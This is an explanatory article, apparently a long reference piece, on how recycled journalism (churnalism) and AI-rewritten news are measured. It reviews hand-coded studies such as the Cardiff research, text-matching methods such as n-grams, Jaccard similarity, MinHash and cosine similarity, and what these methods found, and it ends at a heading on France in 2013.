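# AI-rewritten news and recycled journalism: how each is measured and how they compare

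## What recycled news is and what AI rewriting adds

Much of what newspapers, broadcasters and news websites publish did not start with their own reporters. They buy some of it from news agencies, get more of it free from companies, charities and ministries, and retell a good deal that other outlets reported first. Journalists disparagingly call heavy use of such material churnalism, and they were arguing about how common it was long before computers could reword an article on request. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do that rewording at almost no cost. Whether this has changed the amount or character of recycled news depends on what counts as recycling and how much of it there already was.

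### What agencies sell and press releases offer

A news agency gathers news and sells it to other news organisations. New York newspapers started the Associated Press (AP) in the mid-19th century to share the cost of reporting outside their own territory, according to *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* (Bauder and Lichtenberg, 2026). AP's *Our Purpose* describes the agency as a cooperative whose journalism other news organisations license. Reuters and Britain's Press Association (PA) also sell news this way. Agency stories are called wire copy, after the telegraph wires that once carried them. A small paper with no reporter in Washington can print an agency's Washington story because it has paid for the right. A Daily Mail spokesman told critics, "That is what the agencies are for," in Press Gazette's *‘Churnalism’ study claims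 news mainly PR and wire copy*.

The contracts can allow extensive reuse. The Baron's *On giving credit where it is due* (2012) reproduces the Guardian's working rules for Reuters material at the time: staff could use unlimited amounts, either verbatim or worked into their own copy, if they credited it in the prescribed way. The rules came to light after an editing mistake. Charles Arthur, a Guardian reporter, had taken a Reuters exclusive about Cisco, called the companies involved, added new quotations and signed the piece "Charles Arthur and agencies", but someone deleted "and agencies" during editing. Reuters complained about the missing credit, not about the use of its text. The Guardian's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) still requires journalists to credit the agency when an article contains a significant amount of its copy. They must also check that the paper has permission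 to use the material, and must not pass off other people's work as their own.

News agencies also recycle reports. The Slovenian Press Agency has few correspondents abroad, so it relies on exchange agreements with foreign agencies, and its journalists merge and paraphrase those agencies' reports for Slovenian readers. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) found sentences that matched earlier foreign reports in 52% of the agency's English-language articles. Only 4.4% of the matches were between single sentences; in the rest, the journalists had combined or split sentences. The software looked for sentences with similar meanings in stories from the same day, so the 52% probably includes some cases where two agencies happened to describe an event in similar ways.

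A press release is a statement that an organisation writes about itself and sends to newsrooms, hoping for coverage. Newsrooms need no contract to print it, since the sender wants it published. The head of the Public Relations Society of America, whose members benefit when their text runs unaltered, argued that using a release without attribution is not plagiarism, though he recommended attributing quotations, facts and figures (Tarpley, 2012). He was responding to the case of Steve Penn, a Kansas City Star columnist. The paper fired Penn for presenting passages from releases as his own work, according to Poynter (2011). Penn sued, claiming that organisations issue releases intending papers to reprint them, preferably with little or no editing (Poynter, 2012). Printing a release is legitimate, but putting a columnist's name on it misleads readers about who did the work.

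### Where the word churnalism comes from

Waseem Zakir, a business journalist at BBC Scotland, is usually credited with coining the word "churnalism". Harcup (2008), in *Reporters need to ask what they’re not being told*, recalled first hearing it after a union meeting and then ringing Zakir to ask what it meant. Zakir's complaint was that reporters no longer went out to find stories but processed copy from the wires, "maybe adding the odd local quote". Harcup included the word in a 2004 textbook, to little effect. Barry Popik's *Churnalism (churn + journalism)*, a collection of dated uses, includes one from 2001 in a guide for freelance writers, where the word is a joke about writing fast.

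The word "churnalism" became popular in February 2008, when the Guardian journalist Nick Davies published *Flat Earth News*, a book about the British press. In *Churnalism has taken the place of what we should be doing*, Davies wrote that reporters had become "passive processors of second-hand material", most of which went into stories without proper checks. He blamed owners for cutting staff and raising output, and cited the work diary of a young provincial reporter who, in one week, wrote 48 stories, spent three hours outside the office and met four people face to face.

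Harcup agreed with the diagnosis but objected that the research behind the book seemed to lump agency copy together with public relations material. The objection is fair, because an agency employs reporters to find out what happened, while a press release is one party's account. Agencies also work from releases, which blurs the distinction, but it still matters for judging whether recycling makes news worse. For the purpose of counting, churnalism is news made mainly by reprinting or lightly reworking agency copy, press releases or other outlets' stories, whether or not a particular instance did harm.

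### Four ways two articles can be related

Suppose an agency sends out this invented story: "Engineers closed the Harrow Street bridge in Milden on Tuesday after they found cracks in two steel beams, the county said. About 9,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day." Four other outlets then cover the closure.

| Relation to the agency story | What the outlet publishes |
|---|---|
| Reprint | The same two sentences, word for word, with the agency's credit |
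| Near-copy | "Engineers closed the Harrow Street bridge on Tuesday after they found cracks in two steel beams. About 9,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day." |
| Rewrite | "Drivers in Milden must find another way over the river after the county shut the Harrow Street bridge on Tuesday. Inspections had revealed cracks in a pair of steel beams on the crossing, which carries some 9,000 vehicles daily." |
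| Independent report | "Inspectors warned of rust on the Harrow Street bridge in March, a county memo shows. The bridge closed on Tuesday. Ines Calder, who drives the number 12 bus, said the detour adds 25 minutes to each run." |

A near-copy repeats another article's wording with small edits, such as dropping the town and the attribution to the county. A rewrite, by a person or a machine, gives the other article's information in new wording. An independent report covers the same event with information its author gathered separately.

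The reprint, the near-copy and the rewrite all depend on the agency story. Two articles are dependent when one takes its information from the other, or when both take it from the same source. Two newspapers may each reword the agency's bridge story without seeing the other's version, but a reader who finds the closure reported in both still has only one source for it.

Before language models, most near-copying seems to have been licensed or arranged among publishers. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 150 pairs of articles from 2017 to 2019 that text-matching software had flagged as near-copies. They attributed 52 pairs to a shared agency story, 40 to common ownership and 22 to syndication of other licensed content. Another 8 shared a press release, one involved an outlet republishing another's article, and 27 were false matches. An AI assistant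 drafted these labels, and two of the researchers checked a subset. The method also misses stories taken without permission and thoroughly reworded, so the single case is weak evidence of how common that was.

Real articles often fall between the rows of the table. For *METER*, a study of how British newspapers used PA copy, Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues (2002) asked trained journalists to sort each story as wholly, partially or not derived from the agency. Charles Arthur's Cisco piece would be partially derived, since it relied on Reuters but contained new quotations. Clough and colleagues also noted that shared wording doesn't prove a story came from PA, because stories written independently could still share runs of three or more words with its copy, for instance when both quoted the same speech.

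### What happens when a language model rewords an article

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. When a user asks it to reword an article, it works from the request and the full article, so the names, dates and figures tend to reappear in new sentences. Unless the user connects the model to a search engine or supplies more material, it receives no other information about the event, and nobody calls the county or visits the bridge. Anything the rewrite adds comes from patterns in the model's training text. For example, the rewrite in the table mentions a river that isn't in the agency story, and the bridge could cross a railway. The Guardian's code warns that generative AI "tends to introduce errors and inaccuracies in unpredictable ways".

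The request for an AI rewrite can be a single sentence. Metales and colleagues told three models to retell 200 news articles in their own words, as a different newspaper would, and to "keep every fact, name and number". Their matching software, which had linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the originals, linked none of the rewrites. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025), a benchmark for software that tries to spot AI-written text, includes a similar request to paraphrase "pink slime" stories with the same ideas and tone. These are poor-quality articles from sites that pose as local American newspapers.

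Angle-shifting, unlike either of those requests, rewrites a story so that its facts serve a different emphasis, audience or political slant. The same facts about the bridge could run under "9,000 drivers pay for county's crumbling bridge" or "Sharp-eyed engineers keep 9,000 drivers safe". People did this long before AI. Clough and colleagues give the example of an agency line about a drink-driver who ran into the Queen Mother's official Daimler, which a tabloid rewrote to say that a drunk driver "ploughed into" her "limo". *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, the Cardiff University study by Lewis, Williams and colleagues that Davies commissioned, describes a Daily Mail front page that took its basic information from a PA report on salt guidelines and used it to attack the policy. The Mail also added research and comment from health campaigners, so its version included some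 new reporting.

AI most clearly makes rewriting faster and cheaper. Davies thought 48 stories a week was far too many for one reporter to do properly. A model can reword that many in minutes and write several versions of each with different slants. The operator doesn't need an agency contract either, because the model can rewrite any article on the open web. Some websites now publish little besides these rewrites.

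### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about AI and news tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether a machine wrote the text, whether the text depends on another article, and whether it adds anything new.

Whether a language model wrote an article and whether its information is recycled are separate questions. If a reporter spends a day at the scene and has a language model turn the notes into prose, the article is machine-written, but everything in it is new and it depends on no other article. A sub-editor who pastes in an agency story by hand uses no language model, but the result depends on another article and contains nothing new. AI-text detectors estimate only whether a language model wrote a passage, so a high score does not show where the information came from. The Guardian's code also treats these matters separately. Significant use of generative AI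 needs a senior editor's approval and a notice to readers, while the rule on plagiarism concerns attribution and applies however the text was produced.

Dependence is easier to confuse with a lack of new information, because a copy adds nothing. But journalists' rewrites usually add something. Metales and colleagues collected 63 pairs of differently worded articles from 2017 to 2019 that they judged to share a source. In 52 of them, at least 40% of the names, numbers and quotations in the later article were missing from the earlier one. This somewhat overstates the new reporting, because the software counted a shortened quotation as a new one, and a new name is not always a new fact. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every dependent article as worthless.

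A reader who wants to know whether a claim has been confirmed should care whether articles depend on the same report, because ten reworded versions of it are still only one source. A news agency that sells its copy also cares about this dependence, because its income is at stake. What an article adds mostly determines whether it was worth publishing.

### Why a rise needs a baseline

Measuring what AI rewriting adds to recycled news requires a baseline, which is a measured level of recycling from before language models were in common use. In practice, that means before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Recycling was already common by then. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy elsewhere. They regard that figure as a minimum because their sample held only about 28% of the collection, and many articles' near-copies lay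 outside it. The Cardiff researchers, who traced sources by hand, judged that 60% of the British press articles they studied in 2006 came wholly or mainly from agencies, other media or public relations. Finding that a fifth of this month's articles have a near-copy at another outlet would therefore not be enough to show that AI had increased recycling.

Baselines are scarce despite the long debate over churnalism. *Detecting Textual Reuse* (2019) notes that many researchers have tried to quantify reliance on agency copy, but seldom at a scale large enough to generalise from. The existing figures also measure different things, so the difference between 18.9% and 60% is not meaningful. The first measures matching text, and the second counts stories whose origins a person managed to trace.

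The older kinds of recycling are also changing. Bauder and Lichtenberg report that newspapers once supplied most of AP's revenue and now supply 10% of it. Two of the largest American chains, Gannett and McClatchy, dropped the agency in 2024. A paper that stops buying wire copy will print less of it regardless of AI, so a count of near-copies could fall while machine rewriting grows.

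## How researchers traced recycled stories by hand

The best-known baseline for recycled news is the Cardiff study, which Nick Davies commissioned with money from the Rowntree Foundation. It covers two weeks of British newspapers and broadcasts in spring 2006. Lewis and colleagues called it the first empirical research of its kind.

### Searching for the sources

The researchers chose outlets where they least expected to find recycling: the Guardian, the Times, the Independent, the Daily Telegraph, the mid-market Daily Mail, the BBC and ITV evening news, and two Radio 4 programmes, Today and the World at One. They sampled one week in late March and another in late April, which gave them 2,207 newspaper items, a quarter of them short "news in brief" paragraphs, and 402 broadcast items.

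For each item, a coder looked for agency copy, public relations (PR) material or another outlet's story on the same subject, then judged how much of the item came from it. This was slow work because newspapers seldom named their sources. According to Davies, the Guardian's newsdesk helped capture the material that reached reporters during the two weeks. If a story's origin was still unclear, the researchers interviewed reporters and traced it back. They also spoke to the people who had sent the material. The chairman of a Norfolk dialect society, for instance, told them he had sent his release to 13 regional outlets before the Times and the Guardian ran the story.

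The coders graded every item once for agencies and other media and once for PR. A third grading combined the two. All figures are percentages of items.

| How much came from the source | Agencies and other media (press) | PR (press) | Either (press) | Either (broadcast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 10 | 38 | 21 |
| Mainly | 19 | 9 | 22 | 13 |
| Mixed with other information | 13 | 11 | 13 | 25 |
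| Mainly other information | 8 | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| Unused, suspected or unclear | 5 | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| None found | 25 | 46 | 12 | 18 |

In the agency column, the fifth row means that an agency covered the story but the paper didn't use its copy. In the PR column, it means that the story looked like PR but nobody could find a release. In the last two columns, it means that the coders could not tell where the story came from.

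Of the press items, 49% came wholly or mainly from agencies and other media, 19% from PR, and 60% from one or the other, which the researchers called "pre-packaged" sources. The two kinds overlap because PR often arrives through an agency. Of the 259 items that seemed to come entirely from PR, 47% closely matched agency copy. Broadcasters recycled less, at 34%, partly because their longer items left room for interviews.

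### What "wholly dependent" meant

Lewis, Williams and Franklin described the 30% as "wholly dependent on agency copy" and the next 19% as "strongly derivative" in *Four Rumours and an Explanation* (2008), an academic article on the same data. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (2008), they said more strongly that the 30% repeated agency copy "almost verbatim".

Both descriptions are slightly stronger than the coding supports. The category was "wires/other media", so it also includes stories taken from rival newspapers. The coders also seem to have matched facts and quotations as much as wording. One of their examples of a story that replicated agency copy entirely is a Daily Mail piece about oily fish. Mercury, which distributes copy from regional agencies, had written "higher amounts are advised after a heart attack", and the Mail wrote "After a heart attack higher amounts are advised."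 Other sentences changed more. Some of the 30% would therefore be rewrites, and software that looks for long runs of identical words would miss part of what the coders counted.

The 60% figure also does not measure bad journalism. One story that came entirely from PR was a Times report on a bomb disposal officer's George Cross, which closely followed a Ministry of Defence release. Monck (2008), in *Arguing against Nick Davies*, asked whether anyone should regard that as a fraud on readers, and noted that more than half the PR in the sample came from government, public bodies and charities. The researchers also judged each story's news value, which they admitted was their most subjective category. They thought that 12% of press items had appeared only because of PR, and that another 37% involved PR but were clearly newsworthy.

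The papers gave readers few signs of this. Named journalists had bylines on 72% of press items, and only 1% were credited to PA or another agency. Most of the rest had no byline. The Mail often used "Daily Mail Reporter" for copied stories. A section editor at a national daily described pasting in PA stories and changing them a bit "to mask where it's come from". Since papers license agency copy, the 1% figure is more a sign of poor disclosure than of theft.

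### The 80% and the two 12%s

Davies wrote that 80% of quality home news was "wholly, mainly or partially made up of second-hand material". He added the first four rows of the combined press column (38, 22, 13 and 7), so the total includes stories that were mostly original. For example, it counts stories like a Guardian report on hospital job cuts, whose reporters took a few details from agencies and the BBC and got the rest by interviewing a large number of health trusts. The 60% figure is a better measure of churnalism as defined here because it leaves out items that only included some recycled material.

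The coders found no agency, PR or other media material in 12% of press items, and the origin of another 8% was unclear. A reviewer of *Flat Earth News* in the London Review of Books called the remaining 88% churnalism, counting the stories of unclear origin as recycled.

The other 12% figure is much weaker. It comes from only 112 stories that the coders found were built on a specific factual claim. They judged that 12% of these, about 13 stories, corroborated the claim thoroughly, 18% did so briefly and 70% not at all. Davies concluded that journalists "now effectively check only something like 12 per cent of our facts". But the coders could see only what was published, so a reporter who rang two people to confirm a figure and then printed just the figure would look the same as one who rang nobody.

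Davies also described 54% of stories as containing "clear signs of PR input". That figure combines the 41% that were verified with another 13% that looked like PR but for which no one could find a release.

### Whether workload caused it

Davies based his larger claim, that the problem had got worse, on staffing and page counts. The researchers measured six national dailies during a randomly chosen April week in each of four years. Excluding advertisements, the average paper grew from 14.6 broadsheet pages a day in 1985 to 41 in 2006. Company accounts suggested that editorial staff numbers had changed little, so the researchers concluded that each journalist was filling about three times as much space.

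The page counts look sound, but the staffing figures have serious gaps. The 1985 average covers only two companies, the Guardian's publisher is missing until 1991, and the Mail's publisher is missing throughout. Some later figures include staff on websites and on newly bought titles such as the Belfast Telegraph. Even taken at face value, the averages don't show a steady rise in pages per employee. Between 1995 and 2004, editorial staff per company rose from 533 to 741 and editorial pages from 26.4 to 39, so pages per employee rose only about 6%. Nearly all the increase came before 1995, when the staffing records were least complete. Including web staff and newly bought titles probably makes the later increase look smaller than it was, but nobody can say by how much.

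Monck also objected that freelances, bought-in features, fewer daily editions, computers and mobile phones could all let the same staff fill more pages. Davies had conceded that the figures left out freelances, but argued that work for websites, blogs and podcasts had cut reporters' time still further.

The researchers also surveyed 42 journalists. Thirty thought reporters were producing more stories than a decade earlier, and 38 thought PR played a bigger role. A PA correspondent said he wrote about ten stories a day, up from no more than three when he joined 25 years earlier. These accounts are believable, but they are memories from a small group, and people often remember their trade's past as better than it was.

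*Four Rumours and an Explanation* argues that workload "prompted" the reliance on agencies and PR, and Euromedia Research Group's *United Kingdom*, a later assessment of the country's news media, calls the Cardiff research "strong evidence of a link with employment conditions". It isn't strong evidence of a cause, because the researchers measured recycling only in 2006 and so couldn't show that it had risen since 1985, let alone why. Monck asked for the missing long-term measure of the share of agency copy. He also quoted the historian Michael Schudson on the early 20th century, when American journalists were already circulating estimates that press agents inspired 50% or 60% of the stories in the New York Times.

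Comparing the five newspapers gives only a weak test of whether better-staffed papers recycle less. *Journalism or 'churnalism'* (Ponsford, 2008) puts the share of stories wholly or mainly from pre-packaged sources at 69% for the Times, 68% for the Telegraph, 66% for the Mail, 65% for the Independent and 52% for the Guardian. (These shares are generally higher than the overall 60% because the breakdown by paper omits stories of unclear origin.) The Guardian's workforce nearly doubled between 1991 and 2004, so its low share is consistent with staffing making a difference. But the Guardian also had an owner willing to absorb losses, and five papers are too few to separate the effect of staffing from other differences between them.

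### Starting from the press release

The Cardiff coders worked backwards from published stories, but researchers can also follow a press release forwards. Forde and Johnston (2013) did this in Australia in *The news triumvirate*, tracking PR material into the copy of Australian Associated Press (AAP), the country's one national news agency, and from there into the online editions of city newspapers. Earlier research had usually followed either releases or agency copy. By linking all three stages, Forde and Johnston showed how an agency can distribute someone else's publicity while its name makes the material look checked.

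The pair had been working towards this for some years. A blog post about one of their conference talks (snurb.info, 2009) describes hoax press releases that AAP turned into stories, which Australian newspapers and news sites then published widely. A hoax is an unusually clean test because the event never happened, so no reporter could have learned of it independently. In *The Silent Partner*, Johnston and Forde (2011) traced two more cases from press release to agency to the daily news, and criticised newsrooms for treating agency copy as "gospel". These cases show that press releases can reach the news through an agency, but they are weaker evidence of how much news arrives this way. Forde and Johnston presented the 2013 study as a trial of their method and groundwork for larger work.

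Van Hout and Van Leuven's *Investigating ‘Churnalism’ in Real-Time News* describes a Belgian study that used the forward method on a bigger set of press releases. The researchers took 138 releases that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières issued between 1995 and 2010 and looked for them in four newspapers. They found traces of 55 releases in 105 articles. In 76 of those articles, journalists had added reporting and written more than half the text themselves. The newspapers also used fewer of the charity's releases in 2010 than in 1995. A study of one charity proves little about the whole press, and other charities had begun to compete for the same space, but the result doesn't fit the idea that newspapers steadily came to rely more on press releases.

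Forward tracing shows clearly who copied whom, because the press release came first. It can't show what share of a newspaper is recycled, which a baseline requires, and it misses stories that began elsewhere.

### What people catch and what they miss

Human coders' main advantage is that they can recognise the same information in different words and work out how it got there. In one Cardiff case, a parliamentary committee announced in a release that the tax authority had paid £15.8 billion in tax credits in 2004–05. PA gave the year as 2003–04, and the Express repeated the mistake the next day. A repeated error like this is strong evidence of copying, but only someone with the original release would notice it. Coders can also find several sources in one piece, as when they traced a front-page Telegraph story about Wembley stadium to PA copy and articles in two rival papers, although it carried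 a Telegraph reporter's byline.

Some PR influence leaves no trace that researchers can find. The publicist for the television presenter Noel Edmonds told the researchers that he had avoided press releases and instead "seeded" interviews in a few chosen outlets. Political stories showed less identifiable PR than any other subject, perhaps because political spin happens in conversation. Lewis and colleagues therefore said their PR figures were almost certainly an underestimate.

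The researchers said less about the opposite error, counting original reporting as recycled. The Guardian's report of a murder trial had the same facts and quotations as the agency copy, with some different wording. A reporter at the same hearing might well have written much the same piece. They acknowledged the general problem but thought it unlikely to matter, since most journalists look at the agency's version before they write. That is a reasonable guess about newsroom habits, and the 49% figure depends on it.

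Coders also had to judge whether an item was "mainly" or "mixed", and the Cardiff report gives no figure for how often two coders agreed. Each item counts once, whether it is a 67-word brief or a front-page investigation. Short items relied most on PR, so the recycled share of the words people read was probably lower than the recycled share of items.

PA criticised the report on different grounds in a reply that appeared in Press Gazette's *Press Association hits back at Nick Davies’ claims* (2008). One section of the report had compared ten PR-led stories in the national press with ten stories that supposedly appeared only in alternative media. PA found that it had carried six of the alternative-media stories itself, and the researchers withdrew the section. Justin Lewis called it "the most speculative and least robust" part of the work. The withdrawal did not affect the main counts, which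 came from the content analysis.

The British sample covers only two weeks of domestic news in national outlets, and other hand-coded studies found less recycling. In 4,515 foreign news articles from the four Belgian newspapers, researchers found agency copy in 25%, other outlets' stories in 20.5% and PR in 11.1%. They counted a source only when the article mentioned it, a rule that would have missed most of the uncredited copying in the British sample. Van Hout and Van Leuven also cite a study of the Israeli press in 2001, 2006 and 2011, whose author found changes in sourcing too modest and uneven to call a transformation. They consider Davies's account overly pessimistic, and note that some journalists write short items quickly to make time for their own reporting.

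Content analysis can't show whether a journalist checked copied material before using it, so somebody has to watch the work. Van Hout recorded reporters' keystrokes and screens at the business desk of a Belgian newspaper as they turned press releases and agency stories into 18 articles, then played the recordings back to them and asked for comments. That is far too slow for measuring a whole country's news. The Cardiff method depended on a newsroom's help in capturing material as it came in, so researchers could not go back and collect the same figures for an earlier year such as 1996. Archived articles are easier to get. Nicholls compared them using software in *Detecting Textual Reuse* and found considerably less copying than the Cardiff coders did.

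## How text matching finds copied news, and what it found

Software can compare far more articles than people can read. The Cardiff coders graded about 2,600 items, while the largest study that used software covered 2.5 million. But a program compares words, not information. It can show that two articles share a passage, but a researcher still has to work out why. The amount of copying it finds also depends on how long a passage must be to count as a match and which matches the researcher ignores.

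### From articles to overlaps

The usual method cuts each text into short runs of words and looks for runs that appear in more than one text. *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale* (Nicholls, 2019) applied it to everything that 20 leading American and British news sites published between 13 April and 12 May 2017, more than 162,000 articles. Nicholls compared these with about 125,000 stories from the news agencies AP, Reuters, PA and Agence France-Presse (AFP), and with nearly 25,000 press releases distributed by PR Newswire.

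The program first puts the text in lower case and strips the punctuation, so that "Monday," and "monday" count as the same word. It then moves through the article one word at a time and records each run of n consecutive words, called an n-gram. For example, the invented agency sentence "The city council voted 7 to 2 on Monday to close the Elm Street library" has 15 words and therefore 11 5-grams, from "the city council voted 7" to "close the elm street library".

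Comparing every pair of 162,000 articles would take over 13 billion comparisons. The program avoids this by building an index that lists, for every n-gram, the articles that contain it. To check an article, it looks up each of the article's n-grams in the index. The work then grows in proportion to the amount of text, so a month of news from 20 sites is manageable. The share of an article's n-grams that also appear in other articles measures how much of its wording it shares with them.

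Nicholls sorted the shared n-grams by their probable origin. Some also appeared in agency copy or press releases, and some were inside quotation marks. The rest were unexplained overlaps between news sites, which would include any copying from rivals.

Matching text does not show who copied whom, so Nicholls also had to work out which article came first. Nicholls found the times printed on news sites too unreliable for this. Some pages gave a publication time later than the moment the program downloaded them, and many servers had the wrong time zone. Nicholls instead used the download times, which were within 15 minutes of publication, and ignored matches between articles that appeared less than 15 minutes apart. The first article to use an n-gram counted as its source, and the later ones as possible copies.

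This rule fails when the true source is outside the collection. In May 2017 the Sun and then the Mirror reported that passers-by in Leicester had lifted a car off a small boy. The Mirror credited its video and eyewitness quotations to the Leicester Mercury, a local paper with the same owner. The Sun named no source, and its article looked original because it was the earliest on the 20 sites. Nicholls thought the Sun had probably taken the story from the Mercury too.

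The last step removes boilerplate and other common text that doesn't indicate copying. The most common n-grams in the collection came from AP's copyright notice, which appeared in more than 17,000 articles. Nicholls checked 300 7-grams that occurred more than 20 times each. None of those with 100 or more uses reflected copying; they were web page fragments, job titles such as "white house chief of staff reince priebus", or stock phrases such as "in the early hours of the morning". Nicholls therefore recommended ignoring any 7-gram that appears 50 times or more, and treating an article as original if less than 5% of its 7-grams match another article's. The 50-use limit does discard some real reuse, because news sites quoted a few of President Trump's tweets up to 70 times.

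### Scoring how alike two articles are

Many studies give each pair of articles a single score, most commonly the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct n-grams found in both articles divided by the number found in at least one. Suppose a newspaper prints the Elm Street sentence without the word "city". Deleting the word removes the two 5-grams that contained it and creates a new one, "the council voted 7 to", so the shorter sentence has ten 5-grams. The two versions share 9 of their 12 distinct 5-grams, which gives a score of 0.75.

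Another reporter might write, "Elm Street's library will shut after a 7-2 council vote on Monday." This sentence reports the same decision, vote, place and day, but shares at most two consecutive words with the original. The two sentences therefore have no 5-grams in common, and the score is zero.

Jaccard similarity also falls when one text is much shorter than the other. If a paper prints only the first 100 words of a 500-word agency story, all 96 of its 5-grams come from the agency, but the score is 96/496, or 0.19. Containment, which Princeton University's *Finding near-duplicate documents* defines alongside Jaccard similarity, avoids this by dividing the number of shared n-grams by the number in the suspected copy, so the 100-word brief scores 1.

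For very large collections, researchers estimate the Jaccard similarity with a method called MinHash. The program puts all possible n-grams in a random order and records, for each article, whichever of its n-grams comes first. The first two Elm Street sentences contain twelve different 5-grams between them, and each is equally likely to come first. If one of the 9 shared 5-grams comes first, both sentences record it; otherwise they record different ones. The chance that the records match is therefore 9 in 12, which is the Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many random orders, and the share of orders in which the records match is an estimate of the similarity.

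A Stanford University explanation of the method uses 200 random orders, while Metales and colleagues used 64 in their study of near-copies from 2017 to 2019. With 64, the typical error for a pair whose true score is 0.6 is about 0.06, so some pairs close to a cut-off fall on the wrong side. Locality-sensitive hashing sorts articles into bins so that those with similar records are likely to share one, and the program then compares only articles in the same bin. According to Stanford University lecture slides, the technique is not designed to find articles on the "same topic".

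Cosine similarity compares how often each word appears in two articles, ignoring word order. It treats each article's word counts as a direction in a space with one dimension for every word. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if the articles use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Researchers usually remove very common words first and give rare words more weight. In the Elm Street example, removing words like "the", "to" and "after" leaves ten words in the original and nine in the reworded version. The two versions share seven of these words, so without any weighting the cosine is 7/√(10 × 9), or 0.74.

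| Compared with the original sentence | "city" deleted | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 5-grams | 9 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity, 5-grams | 0.75 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity, 7-grams | 0.70 | 0 |
| Containment, 5-grams | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Cosine similarity looks clearly better in the last column, but it can give a high score to two independent reports of the same event. A second reporter at the council meeting would also write about Elm Street, the library, Monday and a 7-2 vote. Researchers therefore set a high cut-off to exclude such pairs. N-gram matching seldom has this problem because two reporters rarely choose the same five or seven words in a row unless they quote the same speaker.

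### Five words or seven

Shorter n-grams can still match after heavier editing. Nicholls gives the example of a politician's remark about television debates, which two papers quoted slightly differently. In the Mirror, the speaker wanted politicians to "get out and about and meet the voters", and in the Telegraph, to "actually get out and about and meet with voters". The longest run the two quotes share is six words, which contains two 5-grams but no 7-grams. Changing every seventh word of a story leaves no 7-gram intact, but each run of six unchanged words still contains two 5-grams.

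Shorter n-grams also produce more accidental matches. A program that looked for 4-grams would match almost every article quoting an academic "at the University of" anywhere. Few institutions have names long enough to fill a 7-gram, as "at the University of Texas at Austin" does.

Nicholls found similar amounts of agency copy with 5-grams and 7-grams, but much less public relations material with 7-grams. About 10.5 million distinct 5-grams in the news articles matched agency copy, as did 10.9 million distinct 7-grams. For press releases, the number fell from about 177,000 to 33,000. The agency matches remained at 7-grams because sites had pasted in whole passages. Most of the press release matches must have been short, either because journalists had edited the text or because both sides had used the same stock phrase, and counting matches cannot show which. Nicholls preferred 7-grams, partly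 because an accusation of copying can damage someone's reputation. Other studies have used 4-grams or 5-grams, which makes their totals somewhat higher for the same articles.

### How journalists' rewriting affects the match

In the METER study, Clough and colleagues tested these methods against the judgement of trained journalists. They collected 944 stories on court cases and show business that nine British newspapers published between July 1999 and June 2000, along with 772 PA texts on the same events. The journalists judged that 300 of the stories came wholly from PA, 438 partly and 206 not at all. The researchers chose which stories to include, so these numbers don't show how much of the newspapers' output came from PA.

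They then trained a program to sort the 769 court stories into the journalists' three categories, using containment and other similarity scores. They evaluated it with an F1 score, which combines the share of the program's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found. A perfect program scores 1, and the baseline, which used only the size of each category, scored 0.333.

Matching single words scored 0.638, compared with 0.601 for matching runs of three words. Clough and colleagues attributed the difference to shared quotations, which produce matches even in stories not based on PA copy, and to journalists' habit of rewording agency copy, which breaks up longer runs. Earlier plagiarism research had found that runs of three worked well, but people who copy essays may make fewer changes than newspaper staff do.

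The best combination of measures scored only 0.664. Of 262 stories taken wholly from PA, the program labelled 203 correctly and called only 4 independent. Of 341 partly derived stories, it identified 192. So counting words could usually distinguish a rewritten agency story from an unrelated one, but it was poor at recognising stories that combined PA copy with other reporting. Clough and colleagues thought other comparisons of words were unlikely to do much better.

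Matching single words worked in METER, but that success is hard to repeat on a large archive. Clough and colleagues already knew which PA texts covered the same event as each newspaper story, so the program only had to judge how closely the texts matched. A researcher starting with a million unsorted articles has to find the source first, which is hard to do with single words because almost any two English articles share many of them.

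### Britain and America in 2017

Nicholls classed 70.1% of the text in the British and American articles as original and 27.3% as agency copy. Shared quotations made up 1.4%, unexplained overlap between news sites 1.1%, and press releases 0.05%. These are shares of text, whereas the Cardiff percentages are shares of stories, which explains part of the gap between 27.3% and the Cardiff team's 49%. Mail Online and the Washington Post also raised the agency figure considerably, because both published many articles straight from the wire.

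Most of the agency copy carried a credit. Among articles that credited an agency, three-quarters consisted of at least 75% agency text. Among those that didn't, three-quarters contained 1% or less, and nine in ten contained 13% or less. This looks like a large change from the British papers of 2006, which credited agencies on about 1% of items. Some of the change may be real, since automatic feeds often carry the agency's name. But the test would also miss PA stories that a section editor had changed enough to break up the 7-grams, so it can't show that uncredited rewriting had stopped.

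The 1.1% figure does not mean that news sites rarely took stories from each other. To find out why articles matched, Nicholls read 152 randomly chosen pairs of articles that shared at least one 7-gram, and another 65 articles with between 3% and 25% overlap. When at least a fifth of the text matched, the shared material was substantial, but it wasn't always copied from the other article. Many pairs were celebrity stories that quoted the same social media posts, with different writing around them.

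Other pairs clearly did come from rivals, and the journalists had rewritten the text so extensively that Nicholls found it hard to tell copying from coincidence. The people quoted and their words were generally the same, which suggests that the second outlet did no new interviews. Nicholls suspected that journalists disguised the wording on purpose. The 1.1% therefore measures how often sites reused each other's sentences, and is a poor measure of how often they reused each other's reporting.

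The press release figure is even less informative. Only 0.25% of PR Newswire's 7-grams appeared on any of the news sites, but many releases never go through that company. Nicholls quotes the head of a small agency who said it no longer sent out press releases and instead emailed the news copy to journalists. Text matching can't detect copy from those emails unless researchers have collected them.

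Some years earlier, the Media Standards Trust had created Churnalism.com, a public website that offered a simpler version of the same test. Anyone could paste in a press release, and the site compared it with more than three million articles published in Britain since 2007, according to IJNet. It treated a match of more than 20% as a sign that the article was recycled. The site drew over 60,000 visitors in its first month, but they could test a release only if they already had a copy.

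### France in 2013

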